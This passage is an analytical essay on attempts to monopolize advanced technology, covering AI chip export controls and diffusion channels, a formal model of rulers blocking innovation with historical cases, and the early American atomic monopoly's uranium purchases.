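# Monopolizing advanced technology to keep future challengers from competing

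## What a technology monopoly is and how one fails

A technology monopoly exists when one party, or a small group acting together, has a technology that nobody else can build or obtain without its consent. The holder may be a ruler, a state, an alliance or a company. The monopoly becomes political when the holder already has power and others could use the technology to challenge it. Such a holder wants to prevent any later rival, at home or abroad, from gaining countervailing capability, meaning technology good enough to resist the holder or compete with it. The United States was in this position from 1945 to 1949, when it was the only country with the atomic bomb. Governments, companies and researchers now argue over whether anyone could gain and keep a similar monopoly in artificial intelligence (AI).

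In *Locked Down*, an essay on state control of AI, Leicht traces the ambition to monopolize advanced technology back to the first nation states, which disarmed warlords and aristocrats and later took tanks, missiles and supercomputers into their own arsenals. Companies can also monopolize technology. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), five companies control the large models that other AI products build on, and a government might nationalize such firms.

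A monopolist often doesn't need to exclude rivals from a technology completely. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, defines power as the ability to secure the outcomes one favours, even when others resist. By that definition, a leader can hold power over rivals who own plenty of the technology, as long as what they own is too weak to resist with. The paper uses the term "entrenched superiority" for a capability lead that reinforces itself until rival countries or companies can no longer mount the economic and military challenges that have often brought down leaders in the past.

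### Lead, sole possession and denial

People tend to confuse having a lead in a technology, being its only holder, and denying it to others. A lead is the time between one party first gaining a capability and a rival gaining an equal one; the same interval is called the rival's lag. Sole possession means that only one party has the technology, and it ends when the nearest rival catches up. Technology denial is deliberate action to stop others from acquiring or building the technology.

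A company can hold a monopoly on a technology for a time without keeping its rivals from building it, as OpenAI did with GPT-3, a language model it published in May 2020. According to Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies from 2022, DeepMind produced a better model, Gopher, seven months later. DeepMind and Google's AI laboratories already had the computers, data and engineers, but were held back because they did not appreciate how useful such a model would be, or how predictably models improve as they get larger. OpenAI had denied these rivals almost nothing, and by publishing its paper it showed them what they were missing. DeepMind then held back its own paper by about nine months, on the same study's estimate, so for a while outsiders, including OpenAI, could not have known that anyone had overtaken GPT-3.

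It is just as common to deny others a technology without being its only holder. Several states have nuclear weapons, for example, and they work to keep others from getting them.

American policy on computer chips moved from one of these aims towards another in the autumn of 2022. Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, spent much of his speech on speeding up American progress, through $52 billion for chip manufacturing and research and easier immigration for scientists. He also announced a new goal for export controls (laws that require a government licence before goods, software or knowledge pass to foreigners). The United States had tried to stay "only a couple of generations ahead", but for advanced logic and memory chips it would now keep "as large of a lead as possible". Within a month the government issued new rules, which CNAS's *The Illusion of Controls*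 (2023) describes as designed to freeze China's advanced chip production and supercomputing. *United States Announces Export Controls* likewise describes them as an attempt to stop China from using, making and developing high-end chips. A leader content with a two-generation lead can let a rival improve as long as it keeps improving too, but one who wants the largest possible lead has a reason to stop the rival's progress altogether. Sullivan still wanted allies included, so the United States was not trying to be the technology's sole owner.

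Companies can also try to monopolize a technology. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a research report on how small groups might use AI to seize power, suggests that a company with a large enough lead in AI could extend it by buying up chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors or sabotaging their projects.

A lead measured in months reveals little about the size of the advantage. Forethought argues that once AI systems speed up AI research, a delay of months could mean an enormous gap in capability. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that the advantage will shrink. In its model, each extra unit of computing power brings less improvement than the last, so even a company that scales up exponentially faster than everyone else ends with little advantage. If the paper is right, a monopoly can fail even when its controls hold, because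 the technology they protect stops being worth much. However, the result concerns a model's skill at predicting text from a fixed body of data, and it applies to power only if that skill tracks the capabilities that rivals fight over. The paper gives several reasons to think that it does.

### What a challenger has to assemble

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights. In training, computers give the model huge amounts of text, have it predict what comes next, and adjust the weights after each attempt to reduce the error. Running the model means computing an answer to a new input without changing the weights. Both take computing power, or compute, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. The largest training runs of 2025 probably passed 10²⁶, more than 300 times as many, according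 to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models.

An advanced AI model costs far less to copy than to train. Cottier estimates in *Background for "Understanding the diffusion of large language models"* that GPT-3's 175 billion weights take up roughly 350 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone with the weights and enough chips to hold them can run the model.

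Someone who lacks the weights has to build, and building any advanced technology takes materials, machines, knowledge, skilled people and money.

| A challenger needs | In AI | How a holder might withhold it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Materials | Electricity; text and other data | Little scope, since states generate their own power and much of the data is public |
| Machines | AI chips, memory and networking in data centres; the equipment that makes chips | Export controls on a handful of suppliers |
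| Knowledge | Algorithms, training methods, the bare fact that an approach works | Secrecy, late publication |
| Skilled people | Researchers and engineers who have trained large models before | Better pay, restrictive contracts, travel bans |
| Money | Capital for data centres, experiments and failed runs | Bans on investing in rivals |

Writers on AI list slightly different inputs. Cottier names compute, data, algorithmic insights and talent, while a Lawfare article on countries that want their own AI industry lists energy instead of algorithms. All of these inputs take money. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes a loop in which compute produces better models, better models attract customers, and the revenue pays for the next round of infrastructure. A newcomer has to enter the market without that revenue.

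A monopoly holder can withhold machines more easily than anything else a challenger needs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that chips are physical objects, so a supplier can refuse to hand them over, whereas data, algorithms and finished models are much harder to restrict. The supply chain also has chokepoints, steps with so few suppliers that whoever controls them can cut others off. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and that the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors.

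Compute was also what developers trying to match GPT-3 struggled with most. Rethink Priorities estimates that an average project to build a comparable model spent about 16 times as much on compute as on salaries, with a range of 3 to 81. But the inputs partly substitute for one another, so withholding one may only make a challenger spend more on the others. The same study estimates that only the top three to seven laboratories had the talent and hardware to reproduce GPT-3 on a compute budget of about $2 million. With about $10 million, a team of roughly four people with two years' experience between them could have done it, because they could afford to waste computer time.

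The cost of replication also falls with time. The study estimates that the total compute cost was roughly $49 million for OpenAI's GPT-3 and roughly $6 million for Meta's deliberate replica two years later. By then, chips had improved and other laboratories had published tools and methods. More efficient algorithms would have cut the cost further, as a training recipe from 2022 reduces it about threefold. Any fixed level of capability therefore gets harder to guard each year. This helps a challenger that can resist the holder with older capability, but it helps much less if the challenger must match the frontier, because the frontier also advances.

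### Five channels of diffusion

A diffusion channel is a way in which a technology reaches others. There are five that a would-be monopolist has to worry about.

- People carry skills with them, including tacit knowledge, the kind that one learns by doing and can hardly write down. Samuel Slater left England in 1789 with the workings of its cotton-spinning machinery in his head and helped to build an American industry on them.
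- Publications pass on methods, and sometimes the thing itself. From 2022 anyone could download BLOOM, an open-weight model (one whose weights are free for all to take) similar to GPT-3.
- Products teach their buyers. Soviet engineers took apart American B-29 bombers that had landed in the Soviet Far East in 1944, and built a copy. The AI counterpart is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one.
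- Espionage takes what the holder will not sell or print. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union.
- Independent rediscovery needs no contact at all. Mathematicians at the British intelligence agency GCHQ worked out public-key encryption in secret in the early 1970s, and American academics published their own version in 1976.

A holder can try to block four of these with secrecy, guards and a refusal to sell, but secrecy does not prevent rediscovery. Rethink Priorities estimates that if the GPT-3 paper and the research behind it had stayed unpublished, another group would have discovered either the model's capabilities or the underlying scaling laws in about six months (range one to eighteen months). The only defence is to deprive the rediscoverer of something else on the list of needs, which partly explains why governments that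 want to slow a rival's AI try to restrict its access to chips.

That study leaves out espionage and leaks by staff because neither seemed to have mattered so far. This is weak evidence that theft will stay unimportant. The laboratories of 2020 to 2022 published most of their insights, so a thief had less to gain, and theft becomes more valuable as other ways of getting the technology are closed. Leicht expects security officials to cite distillation and stolen weights as grounds for tighter control. A thief who gets the weights still cannot make the next model, but pays only to run the stolen one, not to train it. Rethink Priorities estimated that the largest viable deployment of a GPT-3-like model would cost about 20% as much as developing it.

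Breakout occurs when a challenger builds the denied technology despite the controls, usually by drawing on several channels at once. Datasets, software tools and details of method spread before the technology itself. A monopoly holder can also keep rivals from trying by selling to them. The US federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* proposes supplying allies with American chips and models so that they do not turn to rivals, and Cottier observes that a country or firm that only wants to use current AI has less reason to build its own if it can rent. The supplier can withdraw such a customer's access.

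Sources disagree about how hard AI will be to contain. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) calls it a misconception that one company would build human-level AI and control access to it. Several models already perform about equally well, and the paper compares AI to strong encryption, which the US government failed to contain once free software had spread it. Leicht accepts the encryption example but doubts the analogy, because AI depends on large data centres and on investors whom a government can pressure. The monopoly holder could also use its best AI to monitor chips and watch fast followers, whereas a printer could not use a press to stop other people from printing.

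### Two motives, one set of instruments

Some holders deny a technology to others to keep power, and some do it to prevent misuse of a dangerous technology. The case for the second motive is serious. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* concedes that if only one actor had access to dangerous capabilities, the risk of catastrophic misuse, such as the use of bioweapons, would be much lower, and a sole developer would feel no competitive pressure to skimp on safety. But it argues that regulation, international coordination and technical safeguards could also manage those risks, and that a scramble to become the single holder might push powerful actors into reckless bets. It does not reach a conclusion about the net effect.

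A government afraid of engineered pandemics and a government afraid of losing office or primacy would both restrict chips, guard model weights, license large training runs and vet researchers. Official language often combines the two motives. The US federal government, for example, calls denying compute to adversaries a matter of "both geostrategic competition and national security". An opinion piece from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2022) attacked the strategy in Sullivan's speech as a "denial of technological equality". The export rules are compatible with either side's description, and each side has an interest in its own.

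Restricting a technology can concentrate power even when the motive is sincere. Leicht regards recent American moves to restrict AI as neither scheming nor malicious, but still sees each one consolidating power. Forethought adds that company heads and officials could cite security to claim exclusive access for themselves. Motive probably matters most later, when the danger has passed or a safer arrangement is available and the holder must decide whether to give up its monopoly. The holder's choice of instrument is a weaker clue to its motive than whether it accepts limits on its own use and whether outsiders can inspect that use, though a patient power-seeker could accept both for a time.

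### Kinds of evidence

A formal model can show under what assumptions a ruler gains by blocking a technology, but not how often those assumptions hold. Historical records show when a technology leaked and through which channel. However, the cases are few and skewed toward failed monopolies, because a breakout makes news while a technology suppressed early may leave no trace. Statistical studies cover many more industries or weapons, but they include leaders who hardly tried to exclude anyone, so their averages may understate what a determined effort to deny technology can achieve.

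Controls now in force are the most direct evidence on AI, but they are only a few years old, and a rival's response, such as building its own chip industry, may take much longer to appear. A proposed design for stricter control shows at most that engineers could build it, not that governments would agree to it or that evaders would fail to get around it. Only the arguments about far more capable AI address whether a monopoly could be permanent, and there is the least evidence to test them against. Cottier, whose case studies are among the most detailed on how AI spreads, calls the connection between those studies and the key questions about far more capable AI "highly uncertain".

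## Why rulers block technologies: a formal model and its historical cases

A ruler may block a technology that would make him richer because he fears it would cause him to lose power. Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) model this choice formally in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*. A new technology can raise output, and therefore the ruler's tax revenue for as long as he holds office, but it can also make him more likely to lose office. They call the second effect the political replacement effect, and a ruler who fears it enough will block the technology. When Emperor Francis I of Austria saw plans for a steam railway in the early nineteenth century, he refused his consent, "lest revolution might come into the country".

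An older explanation is that guilds, monopolists and landowners block new technology to protect their incomes. Acemoglu and Robinson object that a group strong enough to block a technology could instead let it in and tax the gains, provided it expected to stay in power. Britain's landed aristocracy kept its power and went along with industrialization, even though industry lowered land values. Citizens also can't easily buy off a ruler who fears losing power. They could promise him a share of the gains after his fall, but by then he couldn't make them pay.

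### The ruler's choice

The model has citizens, an incumbent ruler and an unlimited supply of people who could replace him. In each period, the incumbent first decides whether to adopt a technology that multiplies output by α > 1. Adoption costs nothing. The citizens then learn how costly it would be to remove him, which depends partly on chance, and decide whether to keep him. If they replace him, the new ruler makes his own decision about the technology. Whoever is in office at the end of the period collects the taxes, and a deposed ruler gets nothing from then on.

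A new ruler always adopts the technology, because he has just won power and adoption can only bring him more revenue. Citizens can therefore get the technology by replacing the incumbent. If he has already adopted it, they replace him only when the cost of doing so is negative, for instance because he is incompetent. If he has refused, they will accept a cost of up to α − 1, the output they gain from the technology. With only these assumptions, refusal can only hurt the ruler, so he would never block the technology.

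Blocking enters through one further assumption, that new technology erodes the advantage of being in office. Removing a ruler who has adopted costs μ on average, and removing one who has refused costs γμ, where γ is at least 1. The actual cost falls anywhere within half a unit of the average. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest several reasons for the erosion:

- The technology may enrich a rival group, which spends its new wealth on a bid for power.
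- A ruler knows which regions are restive and concentrates his troops there. After an economic upheaval he no longer knows, so he has to spread them thinly.
- A ruler who has survived for some time is probably well suited to existing conditions, and may turn out to be badly suited to new ones.

A ruler who adopts survives the period with probability ½ + μ, and one who refuses with probability ½ + γμ − (α − 1), with both figures kept between 0 and 1. Taxes are a fixed share of output, so holding office is worth α times as much after adoption. The ruler therefore adopts if

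α × (½ + μ) ≥ ½ + γμ − (α − 1).

Suppose α is 1.1 and γ is 1.8. A ruler with no incumbency advantage (μ = 0) has a 50% chance of surviving if he adopts the technology and 40% if he refuses, so he adopts. A ruler with μ of 0.5 or more is certain to survive either way, so he adopts for the revenue. But at μ = 0.3, his chance of surviving is 80% if he adopts and 94% if he refuses. The extra 10% of revenue doesn't make up for the difference, so he blocks. He does the same whenever μ is between about 0.21 and 0.41.

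The paper's main result is that rulers are most likely to block new technology when they face limited competition but still have reason to fear for their power. Fierce competition forces a ruler to adopt it, while a ruler whose power is completely secure can adopt it without that fear. A planner who cared only about total output would always adopt, so society as a whole loses whenever a ruler blocks.

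### A simplified example

The same trade-off fits into one line of arithmetic if we leave out where the risks come from. (This is a simplification of the model, and its numbers are invented.) Let g be the growth that an innovation brings, q0 the ruler's chance of losing power without it, and q1 his chance of losing power with it. He adopts if

(1 − q1)(1 + g) > (1 − q0).

With growth of 10%, three rulers might compare their options as follows.

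| Ruler | Risk without it (q0) | Risk with it (q1) | Adopting | Refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entrenched | 1% | 2% | 0.98 × 1.10 = 1.078 | 0.99 | Adopts |
| Threatened | 5% | 15% | 0.85 × 1.10 = 0.935 | 0.95 | Blocks |
| Highly contested | 50% | 53% | 0.47 × 1.10 = 0.517 | 0.50 | Adopts |

The threatened ruler would have adopted the innovation if it had raised output by 12% instead of 10%. A ruler therefore has more reason to block a small improvement than a large one that carries the same political risk.

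The outcome here depends on the assumed risks, which the inequality doesn't explain. An entrenched ruler whose risk jumped from 1% to 11% would block too. In the full model, the jump is largest for moderately secure rulers, because a very secure ruler can absorb some turbulence and a very insecure one has little advantage left to lose. The contested ruler also fares better in the full model. If he has no incumbency advantage, adopting lowers his risk because citizens punish refusal.

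### Political stakes and foreign enemies

Many rulers have income that a new technology doesn't increase, such as rents from land worked by serfs. Acemoglu and Robinson call the value of this income the political stakes, and higher stakes make blocking more likely. If the highly contested ruler in the table also draws land rents equal to his current taxes, adopting is worth 0.47 × 2.10 = 0.987 and refusing is worth 0.50 × 2.00 = 1.00, so he blocks. An educated workforce makes blocking less likely because it makes industry more profitable relative to land. But educated people may also find it easier to organize against the ruler, so he may hold back schooling for the same reason he holds back machines.

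The stakes also affect how long blocking lasts. In the basic model, a ruler's choice doesn't depend on how advanced the country is, so if one incumbent blocks, all his successors will do the same once they are established. Technology still advances slowly, because each newcomer adopts an innovation on arrival. If the threatened ruler in the table faced a 5% risk each year, he would last 20 years on average, and the country would wait that long for its next improvement. When land rents are added to the model, blocking can end permanently. Taxes grow with each improvement while the rents stay fixed, so past some level of development no incumbent wants to block. But Acemoglu and Robinson warn that this transition may come very slowly, and for some values of the risks it never comes.

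A foreign enemy can make a ruler stop blocking new technology much sooner. In the model, a more advanced country may invade, and it is more likely to succeed if the country it attacks is backward. Suppose the ruler has an 80% chance of escaping conquest if he refuses the technology and an 88% chance if he adopts it. In peacetime he would block it, because refusing is worth 0.95 to him and adopting 0.935. Under the threat of invasion, refusing is worth 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76 and adopting 0.935 × 0.88 = 0.82, so he adopts it.

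### Railways and factories in four monarchies

Acemoglu and Robinson apply the model to nineteenth-century Europe, where some governments welcomed industry and others fought it. They use the economic historian Paul Bairoch's estimates of industrial output per person, which set Britain in 1900 at 100.

| Country | 1800 | 1860 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 16 | 64 | 115 |
| Germany | 8 | 15 | 85 |
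| Austria-Hungary | 7 | 11 | 32 |
| Russia | 6 | 8 | 20 |

In Britain, the landed aristocracy controlled politics, and the House of Lords protected its interests until after 1906. The aristocrats had also diversified into trade and had few feudal rents left to defend. In the model's terms, they were entrenched and had little at stake. The historian Joel Mokyr writes that they contributed little to the Industrial Revolution but did not resist it. They eventually lost power, but Acemoglu and Robinson argue that gradual concessions, such as the three Reform Acts that widened the vote, kept them in control for about a century longer.

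Before 1848 the Junkers, Prussia's landed nobility, opposed factories in the east because they feared the spread of socialism, and Prussian officials distrusted the early railways. From the 1850s the Junkers allied with the rising industrialists, which secured their position and, after 1870, won them tariffs on farm products. Their opposition faded, and Germany industrialized very quickly.

In Austria, Francis I and his ministers feared that factories would create a working class with revolutionary ideas. They discouraged large enterprises and railways, and the country got its first steam railway only after Francis died in 1835. The government largely kept this policy until the revolution of 1848, after which it freed the peasants and began to promote industry. In Russia, officials under Nicholas I (1825–1855) worried that industry would gather discontented workers in cities and that railways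 would let them move about. Defeat in the Crimean War persuaded the government to change course, and Alexander II began building railways and freed the serfs. Industrial unrest later contributed to the revolution of 1905, so the earlier fears had some basis.

Acemoglu and Robinson used the United States as their example of highly contested politics in a 2002 draft. American politicians faced real elections and had few feudal privileges to protect, and their governments subsidized railways.

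The best evidence for the model is what officials said at the time. In Austria and Russia they gave fear of revolution as a reason for holding industry back, which is the motive the model requires. The evidence for the rest of the model is weaker, because nobody measured how secure each elite was before it made its choice. That makes it easy to call an elite secure because it welcomed industry, or threatened because it resisted. The revolution of 1848, for example, surely made the Habsburgs less secure, but in the model that could push a ruler towards blocking or away from it, depending on how secure he was beforehand. Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge that their interpretations are "necessarily speculative" and call for proper statistical tests.

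The paper is wrong that Russia built only one railway line under Nicholas I. He built railways slowly, but he did not keep them out. A short line from St Petersburg to Tsarskoye Selo opened in 1837, and a much longer one from St Petersburg to Moscow opened in 1851.

Blocking also doesn't explain the whole gap between these countries. Output per person in Russia and Austria-Hungary grew faster once their governments changed course, but between 1860 and 1913 it rose only two and a half to three times, while Germany's rose more than fivefold. Poor schooling and the remains of serfdom probably held both empires back long after their rulers stopped blocking technology.

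### Ottoman limits on printing

By 1480, more than 110 presses were at work in western Europe, only decades after Gutenberg's invention. The Ottoman sultan first authorized a press for Ottoman Turkish, which used the Arabic script, in the 1720s. *The Political Economy of Mass Printing* (Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin, 2010) explains the delay by the sultan's need for legitimacy. He relied on religious scholars to persuade Muslims that he had a right to rule and to collect taxes. The scholars owed their authority to their control over learning, which teachers passed on to students in person. Printed books would have weakened that control, and with it the sultan's ability to raise revenue.

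This theory differs from Acemoglu and Robinson's in that the ruler fears a loss of income, whether or not he also fears losing office. It also gives him a middle course between adopting and refusing. Let θ be the extent to which he permits the technology, from 1 (no use) up to θ* (the most productive use). His revenue is proportional to θe^(kθ), where k is negative if the technology undermines his legitimacy. He then has three options:

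- If k is greater than −1/θ*, he permits every use.
- If k lies between −1 and −1/θ*, he permits use up to a limit of −1/k.
- If k is less than −1, he suppresses the technology.

With θ* = 2 and k = −0.8, for example, the limit is 1.25, and society gets a quarter of the possible gain.

Coşgel and colleagues also consider how hard a restriction is to enforce, which Acemoglu and Robinson leave out. They argue that the Ottomans could easily enforce a rule against Arabic type, since an inspector can recognize a script more easily than judge a book's contents. Suppression was harder in Europe because a printer could move to a neighbouring state. Even the influential scribes' guild of Paris delayed printing for only about 20 years.

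The Ottomans knew about printing and could do it. Jewish immigrants from Spain and Portugal set up a Hebrew press in Istanbul in 1493, Armenians had their own press by the 1560s, and in 1588 the sultan allowed two Italian merchants to import books.

It is much less certain that any sultan banned printing. According to the usual story, Bayezid II forbade it in 1485 and Selim I renewed the ban in 1515, on pain of death. No one has produced either edict. Schwartz (2017), in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?*, traces the story to a rumour in early modern Europe. Nineteenth-century Ottomans took it up, and twentieth-century historians turned it into accepted fact. She argues that European scholars wanted to explain what they saw as Ottoman inadequacy, in a passage reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?* (2023).

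Coşgel and colleagues accept that the edicts are doubtful but still infer a severe restriction. The printer İbrahim Müteferrika asked for permission before he started, and the edict that granted it promised that printing would be "unveiled like a bride and will not again be hidden". That wording suggests that something had stood in the way. But they mention in a footnote that a press in Aleppo was printing Christian works in Arabic type from 1706, two decades before the edict. This is hard to reconcile with a general ban on the script, though it is consistent with a ban on Muslim printing.

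The slow growth of printing after the edict also fits the theory poorly. If a ban had been the main obstacle, many books should have appeared once the sultan lifted it. Müteferrika published only 17 before he fell ill in 1743, and other printers added 16 by the end of the century. Ayalon, in *The Arabic Print Revolution*, notes that the edict listed some ten benefits of printing and predicted that books would become numerous, yet Turkish and Arabic printing in the empire began in earnest only in the nineteenth century. Low demand probably explains part of this, since few people could read and wages were low. But the government also continued to restrict printing. It licensed only selected printers, had scholars check their texts, and kept religious subjects off limits until 1802. We can't tell from the publication figures how much each cause contributed.

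Coşgel and colleagues suggest that the sultan relented because he no longer needed the scholars as much. A few families had come to dominate the highest religious offices, corruption had damaged the scholars' reputation, and provincial notables had become an alternative source of support. If that is right, a ruler may give up a restriction when his political base changes, even if the technology stays the same.

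### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

Portuguese traders brought matchlock guns to Japan in 1543, and Japanese smiths were soon making them in large numbers for the country's civil wars. The Tokugawa family won those wars and ruled from 1603 until the 1860s. Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) describes how Japan mastered firearms and then largely returned to the sword. In Perrin's account, the government gathered gunsmiths in a few places, made them seek permission for orders and let their trade dwindle.

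Historians dispute how far this went and whether "ban" is the right word. David Howell and others have pointed out that Tokugawa villages had many guns, which farmers used for hunting and for driving animals off their crops. Feudal lords also kept stocks of firearms. The shogunate seems to have controlled who could make and own guns without trying to get rid of them.

The shogunate had a motive of the kind Acemoglu and Robinson describe. The great lords had their own armies and were the main threat to the regime, so an open trade in weapons would have helped them. Acemoglu and Robinson read the shogunate's tight restrictions on foreign trade in the same way, as a precaution meant to prolong its rule. But peace is an equally plausible reason for the decline of guns. Japan fought no major war for more than two centuries after the 1630s, so its armies had little reason to buy new weapons or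 improve old ones.

Japan's policy lasted only until better-armed foreigners challenged it. After an American fleet arrived in 1853, its leaders began modernizing the country, taking care over who would benefit. The new government stripped the great lords of their power and left much of industry to a few wealthy families with close ties to the state.

### Blocking and reserving

A ruler who blocks a technology keeps it from everyone, including himself, while one who reserves it uses it and keeps it from others. The steam railway under Francis I of Austria is a case of blocking, because his own government had none either. The Tokugawa, according to the more recent account, mostly reserved guns.

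The Ottomans encountered firearms in the 1380s, and the Janissaries, the sultan's standing infantry, began using them within a few decades. By the mid-sixteenth century most Janissaries carried guns. The provincial cavalry got them later, partly because early guns were awkward to use on horseback and partly, according to Coşgel and colleagues, because the central government wanted to limit the spread of weapons in the countryside. Before 1850, Prussia favoured industry with military uses and distrusted much other industry. Soviet-bloc governments later used typewriters and copiers in their own offices while controlling who else could use them.

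Reserving a technology for his own use is much more attractive to a ruler than blocking it, if he can manage it. In the simplified example, he gets some of the growth while his risk of losing power stays the same or even falls, so he has no reason to refuse. But he often has to give up most of the economic benefit. A railway that carries only troops does little for trade, and a press that prints only decrees does little for learning. Reserving works best when the technology is valuable even if few people use it, as guns were when only a standing army had them.

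A would-be monopolist of AI would normally want to use it while denying it to others. In the famous cases where rulers shut out a technology altogether, they gave up its benefits themselves. Those cases are therefore a poor guide to how hard a would-be monopolist of AI would try.

### What the model leaves out

Acemoglu and Robinson assume that a new technology never makes the ruler harder to remove. This assumption suits railways and factories, but it excludes guns and would exclude surveillance equipment or anything else that helps a ruler control his subjects. If the model included such technologies, the ruler would adopt them, and the two economists note in their draft that rulers always adopt a technology that raises output without raising their risk of removal. The model does not let him adopt a technology and forbid it to everyone else. Coşgel and colleagues include technologies that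 strengthen the ruler, and they explain the quick adoption of Ottoman firearms that way. However, the limit in their model applies to how a technology is used, and they do not model a ruler who competes with his subjects to possess it.

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, blocking a technology also takes no resources and always works. Nobody smuggles a machine across the border, learns how to build it abroad, or reinvents it at home. We can use the model to predict when a ruler would want to keep a technology out, but not whether he could.

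In the model, foreign countries are only a threat. The ruler can't slow their progress, which is why blocking technology failed in Russia and Japan. A state that could hold back its foreign rivals as well as its own subjects would escape this pressure, and its main remaining problem would be its own stagnation. Historical rulers lacked that power, so their failures are weak evidence about how a monopolist who had it would fare.

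The model also treats the elite as a single person. The Junkers became secure because they made a deal with the industrialists, and Acemoglu and Robinson say that explaining such coalitions would require another theory.

### The selection problem

Historians found most of these cases by asking why a country had fallen behind. That method misses rulers who feared a technology would weaken them but adopted it anyway, and rulers who blocked one that turned out not to matter. These cases are therefore evidence that fear of losing power sometimes led a ruler to refuse a technology, but not of how often that happens or whether threatened rulers refuse more often than secure ones.

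Coşgel and colleagues partly address this by arguing that a theory must explain the technologies a government accepted as well as those it resisted. The Ottomans adopted guns enthusiastically, so a general dislike of novelty cannot explain their delay in adopting printing. But two technologies in one empire are a very small sample. A proper test would start with a list of technologies available to many rulers and measure how secure each ruler was before he decided whether to accept them.

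People have also tended to exaggerate the best-known cases when retelling them. Sultans who may never have banned printing became famous for threatening printers with death, and Japan's gun controls became a story about a country giving up guns. A complete ban makes a better story than a patchy restriction that people partly ignored, and anyone who accepts these stories uncritically will overestimate how thoroughly past rulers suppressed technologies.

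## The American atomic monopoly, 1945–1949

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted just over four years, from the first test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945 until the Soviet test in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949. Both governments have released many of their papers, so historians can compare what American officials did to prolong the monopoly with what the Soviet Union was doing at the time.

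General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, was among the officials keenest to keep the monopoly. He wrote in the *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (April 1945) that America's future would be "much safer" if it kept its lead in atomic weapons. He hoped to secure that lead partly by controlling the world's uranium.

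### Buying up the ore

Both routes to a bomb start from natural uranium. Engineers can separate out uranium-235, which makes up about 0.7% of it, or they can put uranium in a reactor, where some of it turns into plutonium. Thorium can also be made into bomb material, so Groves wanted to control it too.

The Nuclear Museum's *Combined Development Trust* (2014) describes how Leslie Groves sought control of foreign supplies of uranium and thorium. His staff read tens of thousands of documents and compiled information on ore in more than fifty countries. In 1944 the United States and Britain founded the Combined Development Trust to buy up these supplies, and Groves became its chairman. To keep Congress from finding out, the Manhattan Project moved tens of millions of dollars into his personal bank account. In 1945 the Trust obtained exclusive rights to the output of the Shinkolobwe mine in the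 Belgian Congo, and the Brazilian and Dutch governments agreed to keep their uranium and thorium from the Soviet Union.

On 3 December 1945, Groves (1945) reported to Secretary of War Robert Patterson that the Trust's group of nations controlled 97% of uranium output from the countries then producing it, but much smaller shares of large deposits of poorer ore.

| Deposits | Share of the Trust's group | Who had the rest |
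|---|---|---|
| In countries already producing | 97% of output | Not stated |
| Lower-grade, fit for early commercial mining | 60% (South Africa) | Sweden |
| Low-grade, usable in ten years or more if cost is no object | 35% (United States and India) | Soviet Union and Argentina |

Groves thought the Soviet Union probably could not use its own ore "unless costs of production are completely disregarded". He also assumed that any atomic project would need a working stock of at least 100 tons of uranium and thorium. But he warned that his figures were rough and that nobody could control the whole world's supply.

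Stalin disregarded the cost. According to *Soviet uranium boosters* (Mellor, 2021), uranium from the poor Soviet ores cost ten times as much to extract as any other metal, and before the war the government had shown little interest in paying for it. In 1944 the secret police took over the mines and put prisoners to work in them. Even so, the count in the spring of 1945 was only 430 tons of ore.

But by the time Groves wrote his memorandum, the Soviet Union already had more than his minimum stock. *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project* (Oleynikov, 2000) reports that Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, had only seven tons of uranium oxide in May 1945. Two physicists, Yuli Khariton and Isaak Kikoin, then searched occupied Germany for more. They learned that a large stock was in a town called Neustadt, tried nine towns of that name, and found over 100 tons in barrels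 at a tannery in the tenth. Another group found nearly 100 tons at a factory in Oranienburg that American aircraft had bombed heavily. Kurchatov put the whole German haul at 300 tons of uranium oxide and other compounds, and believed it had saved a year. The haul was enough to start both the first Soviet research reactor, which took 46 tons of uranium, and the first reactor built to make plutonium, which took 150.

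The American share of world uranium output was a poor measure of how well the policy was working, because a country building its first bomb needs a fixed quantity of uranium, however much its rival has. Wikipedia's *Manhattan Project feed materials program* puts American acquisitions at about 9,100 metric tons by the start of 1947, some thirty times what the Soviet Union took from Germany, but the Soviet amount was still enough to begin with.

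Groves's memorandum also omits the deposits in Czechoslovakia and Germany. The Red Army occupied the Czechoslovak mines at Jáchymov in August 1945, according to the Historical Association, and geologists later found far more uranium across the border in Saxony. East Germany eventually produced about 220,000 tons. The Trust could not buy mines in territory the Red Army held. The Nuclear Museum says that most of the early Soviet ore came from these two countries, and that by 1948 the supply was enough for industrial-scale production.

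The ore policy may still have caused some delay. Mellor writes that lack of uranium stalled the Soviet programme in the first few years after the war. But we can't tell how much of this the Trust caused, since Belgium might have refused to sell to Stalin anyway.

Refusing to sell a material can also reveal a secret. In 1943 Soviet buyers ordered over 450 pounds of uranium compounds from the United States. According to Oleynikov, Groves intervened to get the order approved because a refusal would have hinted at the state of the American programme, and because he hoped to trace the shipment to the Soviet laboratory.

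### Secrecy and the break with Britain

In August 1945 the War Department released the Smyth report, an official account of the science behind the bomb. Officials left out what they considered sensitive, but any reader could learn from it which general methods had worked.

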